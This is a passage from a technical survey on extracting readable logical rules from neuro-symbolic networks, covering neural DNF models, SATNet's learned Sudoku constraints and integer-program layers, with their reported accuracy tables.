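niece(x, y) if niece(x, z) and (aunt(y, x) or uncle(y, x)) and brother(y, z).

The middle condition alone would cover every niece, but also every nephew. The first condition requires x to be female. The last requires y to be z's brother, so the rule never applies to an aunt and her niece, even though it mentions aunts. Johnson and colleagues think the model had not settled on either a rule for uncles or a rule for aunts.

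They also measured how much performance the extracted rules lose. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right answer ranked first, averaged over ten training runs. Kinships describes family ties in an Aboriginal Australian community, and UMLS contains medical concepts.

| | Family | Kinships | UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDR before extraction | 93.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 |
| Extracted rules | 68.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 |

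The extracted rules still did better on Kinships and UMLS than the full DRUM model, which scored 46% and 66%. But they do not closely describe GLIDR. On the family data, GLIDR's first answer was right and the rules' first answer was wrong for at least 25% of queries, so the two agreed on at most about 75%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 88% for Kinships and 83% for UMLS.

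## Networks built to be rounded into logic: neural DNF models

GLIDR's rules were hard to extract because some slots still mixed several relations when training ended. Other models are designed to finish training close to a discrete rule, so a program can extract the rule by rounding the weights.

### Choosing among ready-made rules

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) treat rule learning as a choice among clauses generated in advance. In their version of differentiable inductive logic programming, the user supplies templates that limit the form of the rules, such as the number of variables. The system generates every clause that fits the templates and gives each one a weight. Training raises the weights of clauses that help derive positive examples and lowers the weights of clauses that derive negative ones. After training, the clauses with the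 highest weights form the learned logic program.

Some earlier methods gave each clause an on/off switch and searched for a setting that derived all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A single mislabelled example can make such a setting impossible. The system used weights instead of switches, and still did reasonably well when up to 20% of the training examples were mislabelled.

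One of their examples is learning which numbers are even, given only which number is zero and which number follows which. A correct program is:

- even(x) if zero(x)
- even(x) if even(y) and succ2(y, x)
- succ2(x, y) if succ(x, z) and succ(z, y)

The data contain succ, which links each number to the next, but not succ2, which links each number to the number two places later. The learner has to invent succ2, and a reader has to work out what it means. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge that programs with many invented relations are less readable, although they expect even a complicated program to be easier to understand than a large table of decimals.

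Templates can use a lot of memory. According to Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, the method stores one weight for every candidate program, and its template allows two rules with at most two conditions each. Even with these limits, ten relations and three variables give 90 possible conditions, 4,005 pairs of different conditions and about 8 million pairs of rules. The user must also guess the form of the answer, because training cannot find a rule that does not fit the template. The rules cannot contain "not", so the system could not express "not x5" in Craven's threshold unit unless the user supplied a separate relation for it.

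### A unit that can be "and" or "or"

*pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) built the logic into the network's units instead of using templates, producing a neural DNF model. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of "and" combinations joined by "or", like the three rules for Craven's unit. One layer of the model learns the "and" combinations, and the next layer joins them with "or".

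Both layers use the same semi-symbolic unit. Each input xᵢ lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and the unit computes

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β), where β = δ · (max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 without changing its sign, so the unit outputs "true" if the sum in brackets is positive. In an ordinary network, training can set the bias β freely, but here β depends on the weights and on δ. The unit acts as an "and" when δ is 1 and as an "or" when δ is −1. A negative weight represents a negated condition.

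The table gives the sum for a unit with two inputs, A and B.

| A | B | Weights 6 and 6, δ = 1 (β = −6) | Weights 6 and 6, δ = −1 (β = 6) | Weights 6 and 2, δ = 1 (β = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| true | false | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| false | true | −6 | 6 | −6 |
| false | false | −18 | −6 | −10 |

With equal weights, the unit computes "A and B" or "A or B", depending on δ. If a unit meant to be an "and" has weights of 6 on A and 2 on B, it fires whenever A is true, whatever the value of B. A reader would expect "A and B" because both weights are clearly positive.

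An "and" unit's sum equals its largest weight when all conditions hold, and each failed condition lowers the sum by twice that condition's weight. The unit therefore fires as long as the weights of the failed conditions add up to less than half the largest weight. Here half the largest weight is 3, so the unit still fires if B fails, but not if A fails.

Cingillioglu and Russo derived the bias for equal weights and then used the largest weight for the general case. Using the smallest non-zero weight instead would make every remaining condition strict. But then even a weight of 0.001 would count as a full condition, so training could not drop a condition gradually.

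During training, δ starts near 0 and moves slowly towards 1 or −1. A strict "and" of ten conditions is true for only one of 1,024 possible inputs, so a unit that started out strict would produce the same output for almost every input, leaving little signal for adjusting its weights.

After training, a program turns the weights into rules. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, use four steps, of which they added the second:

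1. Prune. The program sets a weight to 0 if this barely lowers performance.
2. Fine-tune. It retrains the weights that are left.
3. Threshold. It tries a range of cut-offs. Weights above the cut-off in size become 6 or −6 and the others become 0. The program keeps the cut-off that works best on a separate set of examples.
4. Write out the rules. The non-zero weights of each "and" unit are the conditions of a rule, and the "or" layer determines which conclusion the rule supports.

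The value 6 is large enough to bring the output of tanh very close to 1 or −1.

### Accuracy before and after rounding

Rounding worked well when the inputs were already symbols. Cingillioglu and Russo trained models to decide whether a graph (a set of points with labelled links) contained one of several hidden patterns. In the hardest version, the patterns averaged about 51 conditions each. Accuracy was 100% before rounding and 99% after. ILASP and FastLAS, which learn logic programs without a neural network, solved only the easiest version, and FastLAS had not finished the middle one after 16 hours.

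Rounding can even improve accuracy. When the researchers flipped 15% of the facts in the training data for the easiest version, accuracy was 89% before rounding and 100% after, probably because pruning and rounding removed weights that had fitted the noise.

The results were worse when the network also had to learn the conditions themselves from images. Cingillioglu and Russo used five tasks about shapes, such as whether a shape lies between two identical ones. With 5,000 training images, their best type of model for this purpose was at least 96% accurate on new shapes in every task before rounding. Rounding lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points in four tasks, but in the fifth it reduced accuracy to 51%, which is no better than guessing. With 1,000 images, rounding lowered accuracy by 20 points or more in three of the five tasks. The rules were also hard to interpret. In one successful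 run, the researchers could not connect the most important condition with any shape, colour or position.

Baugh and colleagues tested neural DNF models on a real data set of 11,788 birds from 200 species, described by named attributes such as crown colour. Each bird belongs to exactly one species, so during training they added a layer that rejects a prediction if more than one species comes out as true. They removed this layer before extracting the rules.

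The table shows average scores on test birds. A bird scores 1 if the model names only the right species, ½ if it also names one wrong species, and 0 if it misses the right one.

| Species | Neural DNF after training | After pruning and fine-tuning | Extracted rules | FastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.636 | 1.000 |
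| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.225 | out of memory |

Almost all of the loss comes from thresholding. The model scored perfectly before that step, but the task was easier than it sounds. The researchers gave every bird of a species the same list of attributes in both the training and test sets, so the model only had to tell 200 fixed lists apart. An ordinary neural network and an unpruned decision tree also identified every bird correctly. For up to 100 species, FastLAS was the better choice, since its rules were perfect and the shortest.

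Baugh and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is keeping the species mutually exclusive. Their test on artificial data, generated from random rules without noise, supports this. With 25 mutually exclusive classes, the score fell from 0.995 after training to 0.226 for the extracted rules. With 25 independent labels, where several can be true at once, the F1 score fell only from 1.000 to 0.987.

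With only three species, the extracted rules were perfect and very short. One of them, "Laysan albatross if the crown is white", works because neither of the other two species has a white crown, but it would be useless for identifying birds in general. In about half of all the tasks, mostly those with many species, the extracted rules were on average shorter than the paths through a decision tree. However, the longest extracted rule was usually longer than the longest rule from any other method.

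Rules can be poor even when rounding loses little accuracy. In another experiment, the models had to recognise up to 22 kinds of problem from the words in space shuttle reports. With all 22, the neural DNF model's F1 score was 0.094 both before and after rounding, while an ordinary network scored 0.545. The neural DNF model had reached about 0.45 early in training, but making its units behave like logic removed most of that accuracy before any rules were extracted, with the score collapsing once the size of δ passed 0.5.

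Decision trees did better than both networks on the shuttle test reports, but the tree for all 22 problems had 11,878 questions, too many for anyone to read as a whole. Baugh and colleagues attribute the trees' better scores to overfitting, meaning that the trees memorised individual reports, but this is doubtful because overfitting normally lowers scores on new reports like these.

### Splitting units before rounding them

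*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the loss to "entangled" units, like the one with weights 6 and 2, whose behaviour changes when their weights are rounded. A penalty during training can push every weight towards 0, 6 or −6, but entangled units still often appear.

One example is an "and" unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 on inputs x1 to x5. Half the largest weight is 3, so "not x1" and "not x5" must hold, while at most one of "not x2", "not x3" and "x4" may fail. The unit fires on 4 of the 32 possible inputs, and no single "and" rule covers exactly those 4. Rounding all the weights to 6 or −6 gives a rule that requires all five conditions and covers only one of them. A higher cut-off removes the three small weights, and the remaining rule, "not x1 and not x5", covers all 4 inputs but also 4 others on which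 the unit stays off.

Disentangling replaces the unit with several smaller ones. Every new rule keeps the conditions whose weights are at least half the largest. The algorithm then looks for the largest groups of light conditions that can all fail together, and writes one rule for each group, leaving that group out. In the example, each group contains a single condition, which gives three rules:

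- not x1, not x3, x4 and not x5
- not x1, not x2, not x3 and not x5
- not x1, not x2, x4 and not x5

Together they match the unit exactly. M-of-N extraction would express them as one rule that requires "not x1", "not x5" and at least two of the other three conditions.

Rounding lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.106 across ten data sets, while disentangling lowered it by 0.016, so disentangling avoided about 85% of the loss from rounding. The paper gives inconsistent figures for a breast cancer data set, but the share is 84% without it. The table shows six of the ten data sets. Monk is an artificial puzzle. The task in Car is to rate cars on features such as price and safety, in Covertype to predict the type of forest from terrain, and in Yeast to predict which genes will be active next.

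| | Monk | Mushrooms | Diabetes | Car | Covertype | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 lost by rounding | 0.076 | 0.316 | 0.031 | 0.122 | 0.036 | 0.159 |
| F1 lost by disentangling | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| F1 of disentangled rules | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.861 | 0.935 | 0.823 | 0.993 |
| F1 of decision tree | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.959 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Number of rules | 4 | 4 | 28 | 26 | 39 | 48 |
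| Branches of decision tree | 49 | 18 | 31,394 | 109 | 868 | 1,521 |

Before extraction, the neural DNF models performed about as well as ordinary networks. The extracted rules had higher F1 scores than the decision trees on four of the ten data sets, and were much more compact on all of them. But one tree had 31,394 branches, so its size was clearly not limited much, and a stricter limit might have reduced its accuracy only slightly. Baugh and colleagues also tried a method that searches for small trees. On Monk it found a perfect tree with seven branches. On mushrooms its trees were about as small as the extracted rule sets but less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.893.

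The yeast data come from known ground-truth rules. An average F1 score of 0.993 means the extracted rules were very close to the true rules, but at least some runs did not recover them exactly.

Rule counts are also hard to compare when the rules use different kinds of conditions. For diabetes, the model learned conditions of the form "this measurement is above this value", which anyone can read. For Covertype, a second neural network computed the conditions from the terrain data, so a reader cannot tell what the 39 short rules refer to.

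Covertype is also the only data set on which disentangling did worse than plain rounding, probably because disentangling is exact only if every input is 1 or −1, and the second network's outputs can lie in between. The "or" layer has the same problem, because its inputs are the outputs of the "and" units. Suppose an "or" unit has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 and inputs of −0.52 and 0.54. The sum, including the unit's bias, is about 0.2, so the unit fires. Rounding the inputs to −1 and 1 changes the sum to −0.87, so the unit no longer fires. Splitting the "or" units worked worse than rounding them, so Baugh and colleagues split only the "and" units.

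The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses, and the number of rules can also grow quickly. Suppose an "and" unit has one weight of 6 and twenty weights of 0.5. The unit can still activate when any five of the twenty low-weight conditions fail, so an exact description needs 15,504 rules. Rounding would produce a single readable rule, but that rule would be wrong.

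### Keeping the logic exact during training

Logical neural networks prevent the problem by restricting the weights. Sen and colleagues use inputs between 0 and 1, and a number α, such as 0.9, that defines when a value counts as true (at least α) or false (at most 1 − α). An "and" unit computes

β − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂),

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Training may choose β and the weights, but only if the output is false whenever an input is false, and true whenever both inputs are true.

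With weights of 6 and 2 and α = 0.9, these constraints keep β between 1.7 and 1.9. If A is fully true and B fully false, the result is β − 2, which is negative, so the output is 0. The unit now computes "A and B" correctly, whereas a semi-symbolic unit with the same weights ignored B.

Ordinary training methods do not enforce the constraints that provide this guarantee, so Sen and colleagues had to develop methods that do. The constraints also become tighter as an "and" gains conditions. An "and" of ten conditions can satisfy them only if α is above 10/11, so its inputs have to be close to 0 or 1 to count as false or true. The user still has to supply a template, although it can be more flexible than Evans and Grefenstette's. Sen and colleagues report that their rules ranked missing facts in knowledge graphs 4% to 16% better than the best earlier rule-based results.

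Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, avoid explicit templates. Their system, DFOL, stores each rule as a row of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each possible condition. Training pushes each row to add up to 1, and the rule applies when the numbers of the true conditions add up to 1. If the row adds up to exactly 1, this happens only when every condition with a non-zero number is true, so the row is an exact "and". Training also penalises rules whose variables are not properly connected, which limits their form much as a template would.

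A trained row may still be ambiguous. If its numbers are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a rule with one condition, 0.1 gives two and 0.01 gives three. One solution is to extract rules at many cut-offs and keep those that are usually right on the training data. This avoids the need for one cut-off that suits every rule, but it selects for accuracy on the data rather than fidelity to the network. For example, the one-condition rule might be kept even though the network almost never produces that conclusion when only the first condition holds.

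## Decoding SATNet's learned Sudoku rules

Rounding makes neural DNF models somewhat less accurate, but most of their rules remain intact on easy tasks. In SATNet, rounding destroys all the rules. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network layer that learns constraints, such as the rules of Sudoku, from solved examples. The layer's weights are designed as a relaxed list of logical clauses, so the rules should have been easy to read from a trained SATNet.

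### How SATNet learns constraints

SATNet is based on MaxSAT, the problem of finding a truth assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. In Sudoku, each variable represents whether a given cell contains a given digit, so a 9×9 grid has 729 variables. SATNet has to learn the clauses.

SATNet stores its learned clauses in a matrix S, with one row per clause and one column per variable. In the basic scheme, an entry is 1 if the variable appears in the clause, −1 if its negation does, and 0 if neither does. An extra column stands for "true" and has −1 in every row. But training has to adjust the entries gradually, so in practice they can be any real numbers.

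The variables have to change gradually too. SATNet therefore represents each one as a vector of length 1, and one fixed vector represents "true". A variable is true if its vector points the same way as that one, false if it points the opposite way, and uncertain in between. SATNet solves a puzzle as follows:

1. Fix the vectors for the cells that the puzzle fills in, and give the unknown variables random vectors.
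2. For each row of S, multiply every vector by its entry, add up the results and square the length of the sum. The total over all rows is the penalty.
3. Turn the unknown vectors, one at a time, to the direction that makes the penalty smallest. Repeat until they stop moving.
4. Convert each vector's angle into a probability. A vector at right angles to "true" gives 50%.

Training compares these probabilities with the solved puzzle and adjusts S. The user chooses how many rows S has and can add auxiliary variables, which do not correspond to anything in the puzzle but let SATNet represent intermediate results.

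For 9×9 Sudoku, Wang and colleagues used 600 rows and 300 auxiliary variables, for a total of 618,000 weights. After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. It did equally well when they shuffled the variables in the same way in every puzzle to hide which cells were neighbours. A convolutional network, the usual choice for grids and images, solved 0.04% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the shuffled ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that SATNet had learned the rules of the game.

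### Why the clause matrix cannot be read

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, tried to find those rules in the weights. They started with 4×4 Sudoku, where each row, column and 2×2 block contains the digits 1 to 4. SATNet solved 99.89% of the test puzzles. The researchers then rounded every entry of S to 1, −1 or 0 and gave the resulting clauses to an exact MaxSAT solver. They tried every possible cut-off for the rounding, but no list of clauses solved any test puzzle.

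Next they tried the reverse and put the true rules of 4×4 Sudoku into S as clauses. SATNet then solved only 53.95% of the test puzzles, far fewer than with its learned weights.

The job-applicant example suggests why. The row for the clause "a or b or c" has a 1 for each variable and −1 in the "true" column. If every variable is definitely true or false, the vectors reduce to 1 and −1, and the penalty is easy to calculate. The table compares this row with one that differs only in the "true" column.

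| Applicants who get the job | Penalty with −1 for "true" | Penalty with 1 for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

A correct penalty for "a or b or c" would be high when none of the three is true and equally low when one, two or three are true. The actual penalty is lowest when exactly two are true. Other clauses, such as "not a or not b", sometimes compensate for this. For example, if a cell has four possible digits, with one clause requiring at least one digit and six clauses forbidding pairs, the total penalty is 15 whether the cell contains one digit or two. Wang and colleagues scale down the rows for longer clauses, which breaks this tie in favour of one digit, so the tie is at most part of the explanation.

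The last column of the table shows how learned weights can still work. The penalty is 0 when exactly one applicant gets the job and higher otherwise, so this single row expresses the whole constraint. But someone who reads the row as a clause would see only "a or b or c", which is a different rule. A row of S is a weighted sum that training pushes towards zero, and it need not correspond to any clause.

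Some rules vanish from S completely. One is parity, where c must be true if exactly one of a and b is true, and false otherwise. Four clauses express this:

| Clause | "True" | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a or not b or not c | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a or b or not c | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a or not b or c | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| not a or b or c | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty depends on S only through C = SᵀS, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of C is the sum of the row-by-row products of two columns of S. For a and b this sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other pair of different columns. A column paired with itself gives 4, but these entries add the same amount to the penalty for every assignment because each vector always has length 1. The total penalty is therefore 16 for all eight assignments, right or wrong.

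Parity does not appear in C because C describes only pairs of variables, and any two variables here are uncorrelated. For example, knowing a alone tells you nothing about c.

### The maximum equality reading

Li and colleagues therefore gave up on S and interpreted C. For each pair of variables, the penalty includes the pair's entry in C times the dot product of their vectors. The dot product is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive entry lowers the penalty when the two variables differ, and a negative entry lowers it when they are equal.

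If the variables can only be true or false, minimising the penalty is the same as maximising a score in which each pair with entry c adds −2c if its two variables are equal and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call this the "maximum equality" formulation.

Take the row with four 1s, which means that exactly one applicant gets the job. Every pair of different columns has the entry 1 in C, so the score is highest when as many pairs as possible differ. Differing from "true" means being false, which gives six conditions:

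- a and b differ
- a and c differ
- b and c differ
- a is false
- b is false
- c is false

If exactly one of a, b and c gets the job, four of the six conditions hold. If nobody or two people get it, three hold, and if all three do, none holds. No assignment satisfies all six conditions, but the assignments that satisfy the most are exactly the correct ones.

Standard solvers don't accept equality conditions, so Li and colleagues translate them into weighted MaxSAT, in which each clause has a weight and the solver looks for the assignment that satisfies clauses of the greatest total weight. Some clauses are "hard", meaning that every solution must satisfy them. To reward a and b for being equal with weight w, the translation adds a new variable d and three clauses:

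- not a or b or not d (hard)
- a or not b or not d (hard)
- d (weight w)

The hard clauses allow d to be true only if a and b are equal, so a solution gains w only in that case. Rewarding a difference between a and b also takes three clauses. Expressing the constraint with six such conditions therefore takes 18 clauses and six new variables, while four ordinary clauses are enough.

Li and colleagues also prove that C can represent any rule of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without variables for objects. The proof begins with two-item clauses. "a or b" becomes three equality conditions with a positive weight w, which subtract w if a equals b, add w if a is true, and add w if b is true. The total is w if at least one is true and −w if both are false. Clauses with negations work the same way with some of the signs changed.

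Parity, like longer clauses, needs auxiliary variables. Here the auxiliary variable d is true when a and b are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the parity rule becomes a + b = c + 2d, as in binary addition. A single row of S can store this equation, and the resulting C now has nonzero entries off the diagonal. When Li and colleagues used their own translation to put the parity rules into C, SATNet solved the task perfectly.

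The proof shows that suitable weights exist if there are enough auxiliary variables, but not that training will find them. According to *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), Pinkas had already shown in the 1990s how to translate weighted logical formulas into networks with symmetric connections and back, so that minimising the network's energy satisfies the formulas as well as possible.

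In an ordinary SATNet, almost every pair of variables has a non-zero entry in C, so the formula includes almost every pair. Li and colleagues built a sparse variant, SATNet\*, that learns C directly and sets small entries to zero in every round of training. A typical cut-off is one fifth of the average size of the non-zero entries. On 4×4 Sudoku, about 53% of the final entries were zero and test accuracy was 99.90%, so the removed entries had contributed very little.

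### Functional equivalence

The decoded formula looks nothing like the written rules of Sudoku, so comparing them line by line is pointless. Li and colleagues instead test functional equivalence, which means that two sets of rules give the same solutions for every admissible partial input, however different they look. They define two versions:

- Unique functional equivalence: whenever the true rules allow exactly one way to complete a partial input, the formula has exactly one best solution, and it is the same one.
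- General functional equivalence: whenever the true rules allow at least one completion, every best solution of the formula obeys the true rules.

Both definitions ignore the values of auxiliary variables. General equivalence is stricter because it also covers inputs with several valid completions, but it still allows the formula to omit some of those completions. Suppose the job formula gave an extra half point if a got the job. With no other information, its only best solution would be a, although the rules equally allow b and c. The formula would still satisfy general equivalence, because its best solution would obey the rules for every partial input.

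One shortcut for proving general equivalence is to find a threshold that separates the scores of all valid assignments from those of all invalid ones. If such a threshold exists, the best solution is valid whenever a valid one exists. In the original job example, any threshold between 3 and 4 works. Some equivalent formulas have no such threshold, so the shortcut can't prove their equivalence.

For 4×4 Sudoku, Li and colleagues listed all 85,632 puzzles that have a unique solution and no superfluous hints. They trained on 90% of these and tested on the rest. The decoded formula, together with an exact solver, solved every test puzzle. They verified unique functional equivalence by checking the full list. This check also covers puzzles with superfluous hints, because extra hints only remove competing solutions and leave the best one in place.

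This is much stronger evidence than test accuracy, although the learning problem was easy. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist, and the training set contained about 77,000 puzzles.

The formula was also more accurate than the SATNet it came from. It solved 100% of the test puzzles, while SATNet failed on about nine, so the formula's fidelity to SATNet was 99.89%. The formula describes the problem that SATNet solves only approximately, and leaves out the mistakes caused by that approximation.

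With the added rule that no cell contains two digits, the researchers could prove general equivalence through the threshold shortcut. They could also convert this rule into a matrix and add it to C, because the weights of two sets of conditions add up. After this change, SATNet\* solved all the test puzzles, including those it had previously got wrong.

The method also worked on three tasks with streams of bits: parity, binary addition, and counting a symbol's occurrences modulo a fixed number. SATNet solved every test case. Each step has few possible inputs, so Li and colleagues checked them all and confirmed general equivalence.

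On 9×9 Sudoku, SATNet solved 88.30% of the test puzzles. The formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and two solvers ran for hours without either verifying it or finding a counterexample. The sparse variant learned more slowly and still produced hundreds of thousands of clauses.

The researchers could compare scores only on the puzzles SATNet had got wrong. The correct grid always scored higher than SATNet's answer, so SATNet had missed a higher-scoring grid. But some third grid could score higher still, in which case the formula would be wrong. It is therefore unknown whether the 9×9 formula expresses the rules of Sudoku.

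### How readable the formula is

Sudoku requires every row, column and block to contain each digit exactly once. These rules are much longer when written as logic. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) expresses the 4×4 rules as a long chain of conditions over all cells, rows, columns and blocks. Writing them as ordinary clauses takes 16 clauses to ensure that every cell has a digit, 96 to prevent two digits in one cell, and 224 to prevent repeated digits in a row, column or block.

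The decoded formula can have up to three clauses for each pair of variables, counting "true" as an extra variable, so with n variables and no auxiliary ones it has at most 3 · n(n + 1)/2 clauses.

| | 4×4 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 64 | 729 |
| Ordinary clauses that suffice | 336 | 10,287 |
| Pairs, including "true" | 2,080 | 266,085 |
| Clauses in the decoded formula, at most | 6,240 | 798,255 |

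Auxiliary variables raise the limit further. With the 300 that Wang and colleagues used, it would be about 1.6 million for the 9×9 grid.

Li and colleagues call their decoded rules interpretable, which is fair if "interpretable" means that the formula has an exact logical meaning. Unlike with S, a solver can use the formula, a program can compare it with the true rules, and an engineer can repair it by adding a missing rule.

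The claim is hard to accept if it means that a person can read the formula. The ordinary clauses are numerous, but each one is a rule that every solved grid obeys, such as "these two cells do not both contain a 3". A reader could understand one of them alone and soon notice the pattern in the rest. But even a correct solution violates many of the decoded formula's soft clauses, just as the right answer in the job example violates two of the six conditions. Only the total score matters, so the reader would have to consider thousands of weights together. Li and colleagues tested the formula with solvers but not with people, and the equivalence check required already knowing the rules of Sudoku.

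### Symmetries and later systems

Rules with symmetries may have a shorter description. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a solved Sudoku gives another solved Sudoku, as does swapping two rows that run through the same blocks or swapping whole bands of three rows. In *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet*, Lim, Oh and Yang (2022) require C to respect such symmetries, so C must have the same entry for any two pairs of variables that a symmetry maps onto each other.

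This leaves 18 numbers to learn for 9×9 Sudoku. Two variables can refer to the same row, different rows in the same band, or rows in different bands. The same three options apply to columns, and the digits can be equal or different, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 kinds of pair.

A table of 18 numbers is short enough to read. The rules of Sudoku forbid both variables from being true in six of the 18 cases. One is the case of different digits in the same cell, and the other five cover the same digit in two cells that share a row, column or block. A reader could check whether the learned numbers for these six cases differ from the rest. Lim and colleagues, however, reduced the number of weights to make learning easier, and measured the effect on accuracy.

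| Model | Sudoku | Rubik's cube |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet without auxiliary variables | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| SATNet with 300 auxiliary variables | 97.9% | 56.5% |
| Symmetries supplied by the researchers | 99.2% | 66.9% |
| Symmetries found automatically | 99.5% | 68.1% |

The Rubik's cube task was to fill in missing colours so that the cube could be solved. Li and colleagues may have got only 88.30% on 9×9 Sudoku because they used no auxiliary variables, since plain SATNet without them scored almost the same in the table. Another possible reason is that they dropped the original experiment's built-in guarantee of one digit per cell.

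The algorithm in the last row of the table searched for groups of similar entries in C after a few rounds of ordinary training. It found all the symmetries of Sudoku in each of ten trials. For Rubik's cube, it found only some of the symmetries and also proposed wrong ones, because the relevant entries did not form clear groups. This is a modest kind of rule extraction. "Swapping two digits never matters" is a readable fact about the learned constraints, but it does not determine them, since a puzzle that allowed each digit twice in every row would have the same symmetry.

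Other researchers have since changed the learning method so that it requires less decoding. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) describe the decoded 9×9 formula as unsolvable in practice. When they tested SATNet on puzzles with only 17 hints, the fewest that can determine a unique solution, its accuracy fell to about 86%.

Defresne and colleagues' own system learns a cost for each combination of digits in each pair of cells. Once it learns that digits cannot repeat in a row, it can work out any missing digit from the other eight in the row, so training on solved grids gives it no reason to learn the rules for columns and blocks. They solved this problem by making the system ignore ten randomly chosen cells whenever it predicts a digit.

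After training on 100 puzzles, the system solved all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 hints. The researchers then turned high costs into strict prohibitions if the forbidden combination never occurred in the training data. This gave exactly the 810 pairs of cells that must differ. Each constraint is easy to read, and together they are provably the same as the rules of Sudoku. But the system could only learn constraints between two cells, which happens to suit Sudoku very well.

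*Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) also restricts the form of the constraints in advance and reports a similar success, with 324 constraints that match the true rules one to one. *Casper* (2026) goes further by supplying the 27 rows, columns and blocks, along with the rule that none may contain a digit twice. People wrote these constraints, so they are readable without any extraction.

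## Learned integer programs: CombOptNet and ILP-Loss

In SATNet's decoded formula, even a correct solution violates many conditions, and only the total score matters. A solution to an integer linear program (ILP), however, must satisfy every constraint, so a person could in principle read the constraints one at a time. Neural ILP models learn such a program from solved examples.

### A small integer program

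Suppose a hiker can carry 7 kg and has three items to choose from. A weighs 5 kg and has a value of 11, B weighs 4 kg and has a value of 7, and C weighs 3 kg and has a value of 6. If a, b and c are 1 for packed items and 0 for the rest, the problem is to

maximise 11a + 7b + 6c, subject to 5a + 4b + 3c ≤ 7.

The best choice is B and C, with a total value of 13. A alone is worth only 11, and adding B or C makes the load too heavy.

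Such problems are hard because the variables must be whole numbers. If the hiker could pack fractions, the best load would be all of A and two thirds of C, with a value of 15. Rounding up to all of C gives a load of 8 kg, which is too heavy, and rounding down leaves only A, which is not the best choice.

Sudoku also fits this form. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (Williams, 2026) uses the same 729 yes/no variables as SATNet, one for each digit in each cell. Every rule is an equation in which nine variables add up to 1. For example, one equation covers the nine possible digits in the top left cell, and another covers the nine places for a 4 in the first row. There are 324 equations, 81 each for cells, rows, columns and blocks.

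The rules are this simple only because of the choice of variables. According to Williams, students often suggest using one variable per cell to hold its digit and requiring every row, column and block to add up to 45, but a grid full of 5s also meets that requirement. A correct version with these variables takes 1,620 inequalities and 810 extra variables. The neural ILP models for Sudoku receive the 729 yes/no variables from their designers, so a short, readable set of constraints exists for them to learn.

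### Training through a solver

A neural ILP layer finds whole numbers z that minimise the cost c·z subject to Az + b ≥ 0. Each row of A, with the matching entry of b, defines one constraint. Training can adjust the costs, the constraints or both. When the Sudoku hints are digits, the costs are known, since each hint that the solution respects lowers the cost by 1. Only the constraints need to be learned, and they are the same for every puzzle. In visual Sudoku, the hints are images of handwritten digits, and a second network must learn to turn the images into costs.

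As with SATNet, training has to proceed in small steps, but here a small change to a constraint usually has no effect on the solution. If the hiker's limit rises from 7 to 7.5 kg, the best choice is still B and C. At 8 kg, it switches to A and C. The gradient, which measures the effect of a small change, is therefore zero almost everywhere.

An earlier system, *OptNet* (2017) by Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter, avoided the problem by letting the variables take fractional values. It learned 4×4 Sudoku from solved puzzles, and fractions do little harm there because they approximate Sudoku well. Paulus, Rolínek and colleagues (2021), in *CombOptNet*, kept the whole numbers and replaced the zero gradient with a geometric rule. Each training step works as follows:

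1. Solve the current integer program with a standard solver.
2. Compare the answer with the correct one, and work out which way each variable should move.
3. Choose nearby whole-number points in that direction as targets.
4. If a target violates some constraints, move those constraints towards it so that they come closer to allowing it. If a target is already allowed, move the nearest constraint towards the solver's answer, to exclude that answer, and adjust the costs in the target's favour.

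Suppose the learned limit is 7 kg but the correct answer is A and C, which weigh 8 kg. The update raises the limit or lowers the learned weights of A and C. Now suppose the learned limit is 8.5 kg, so the solver picks A and C, but the correct answer is B and C. The constraint already allows B and C, so the update tightens it until A and C no longer fit.

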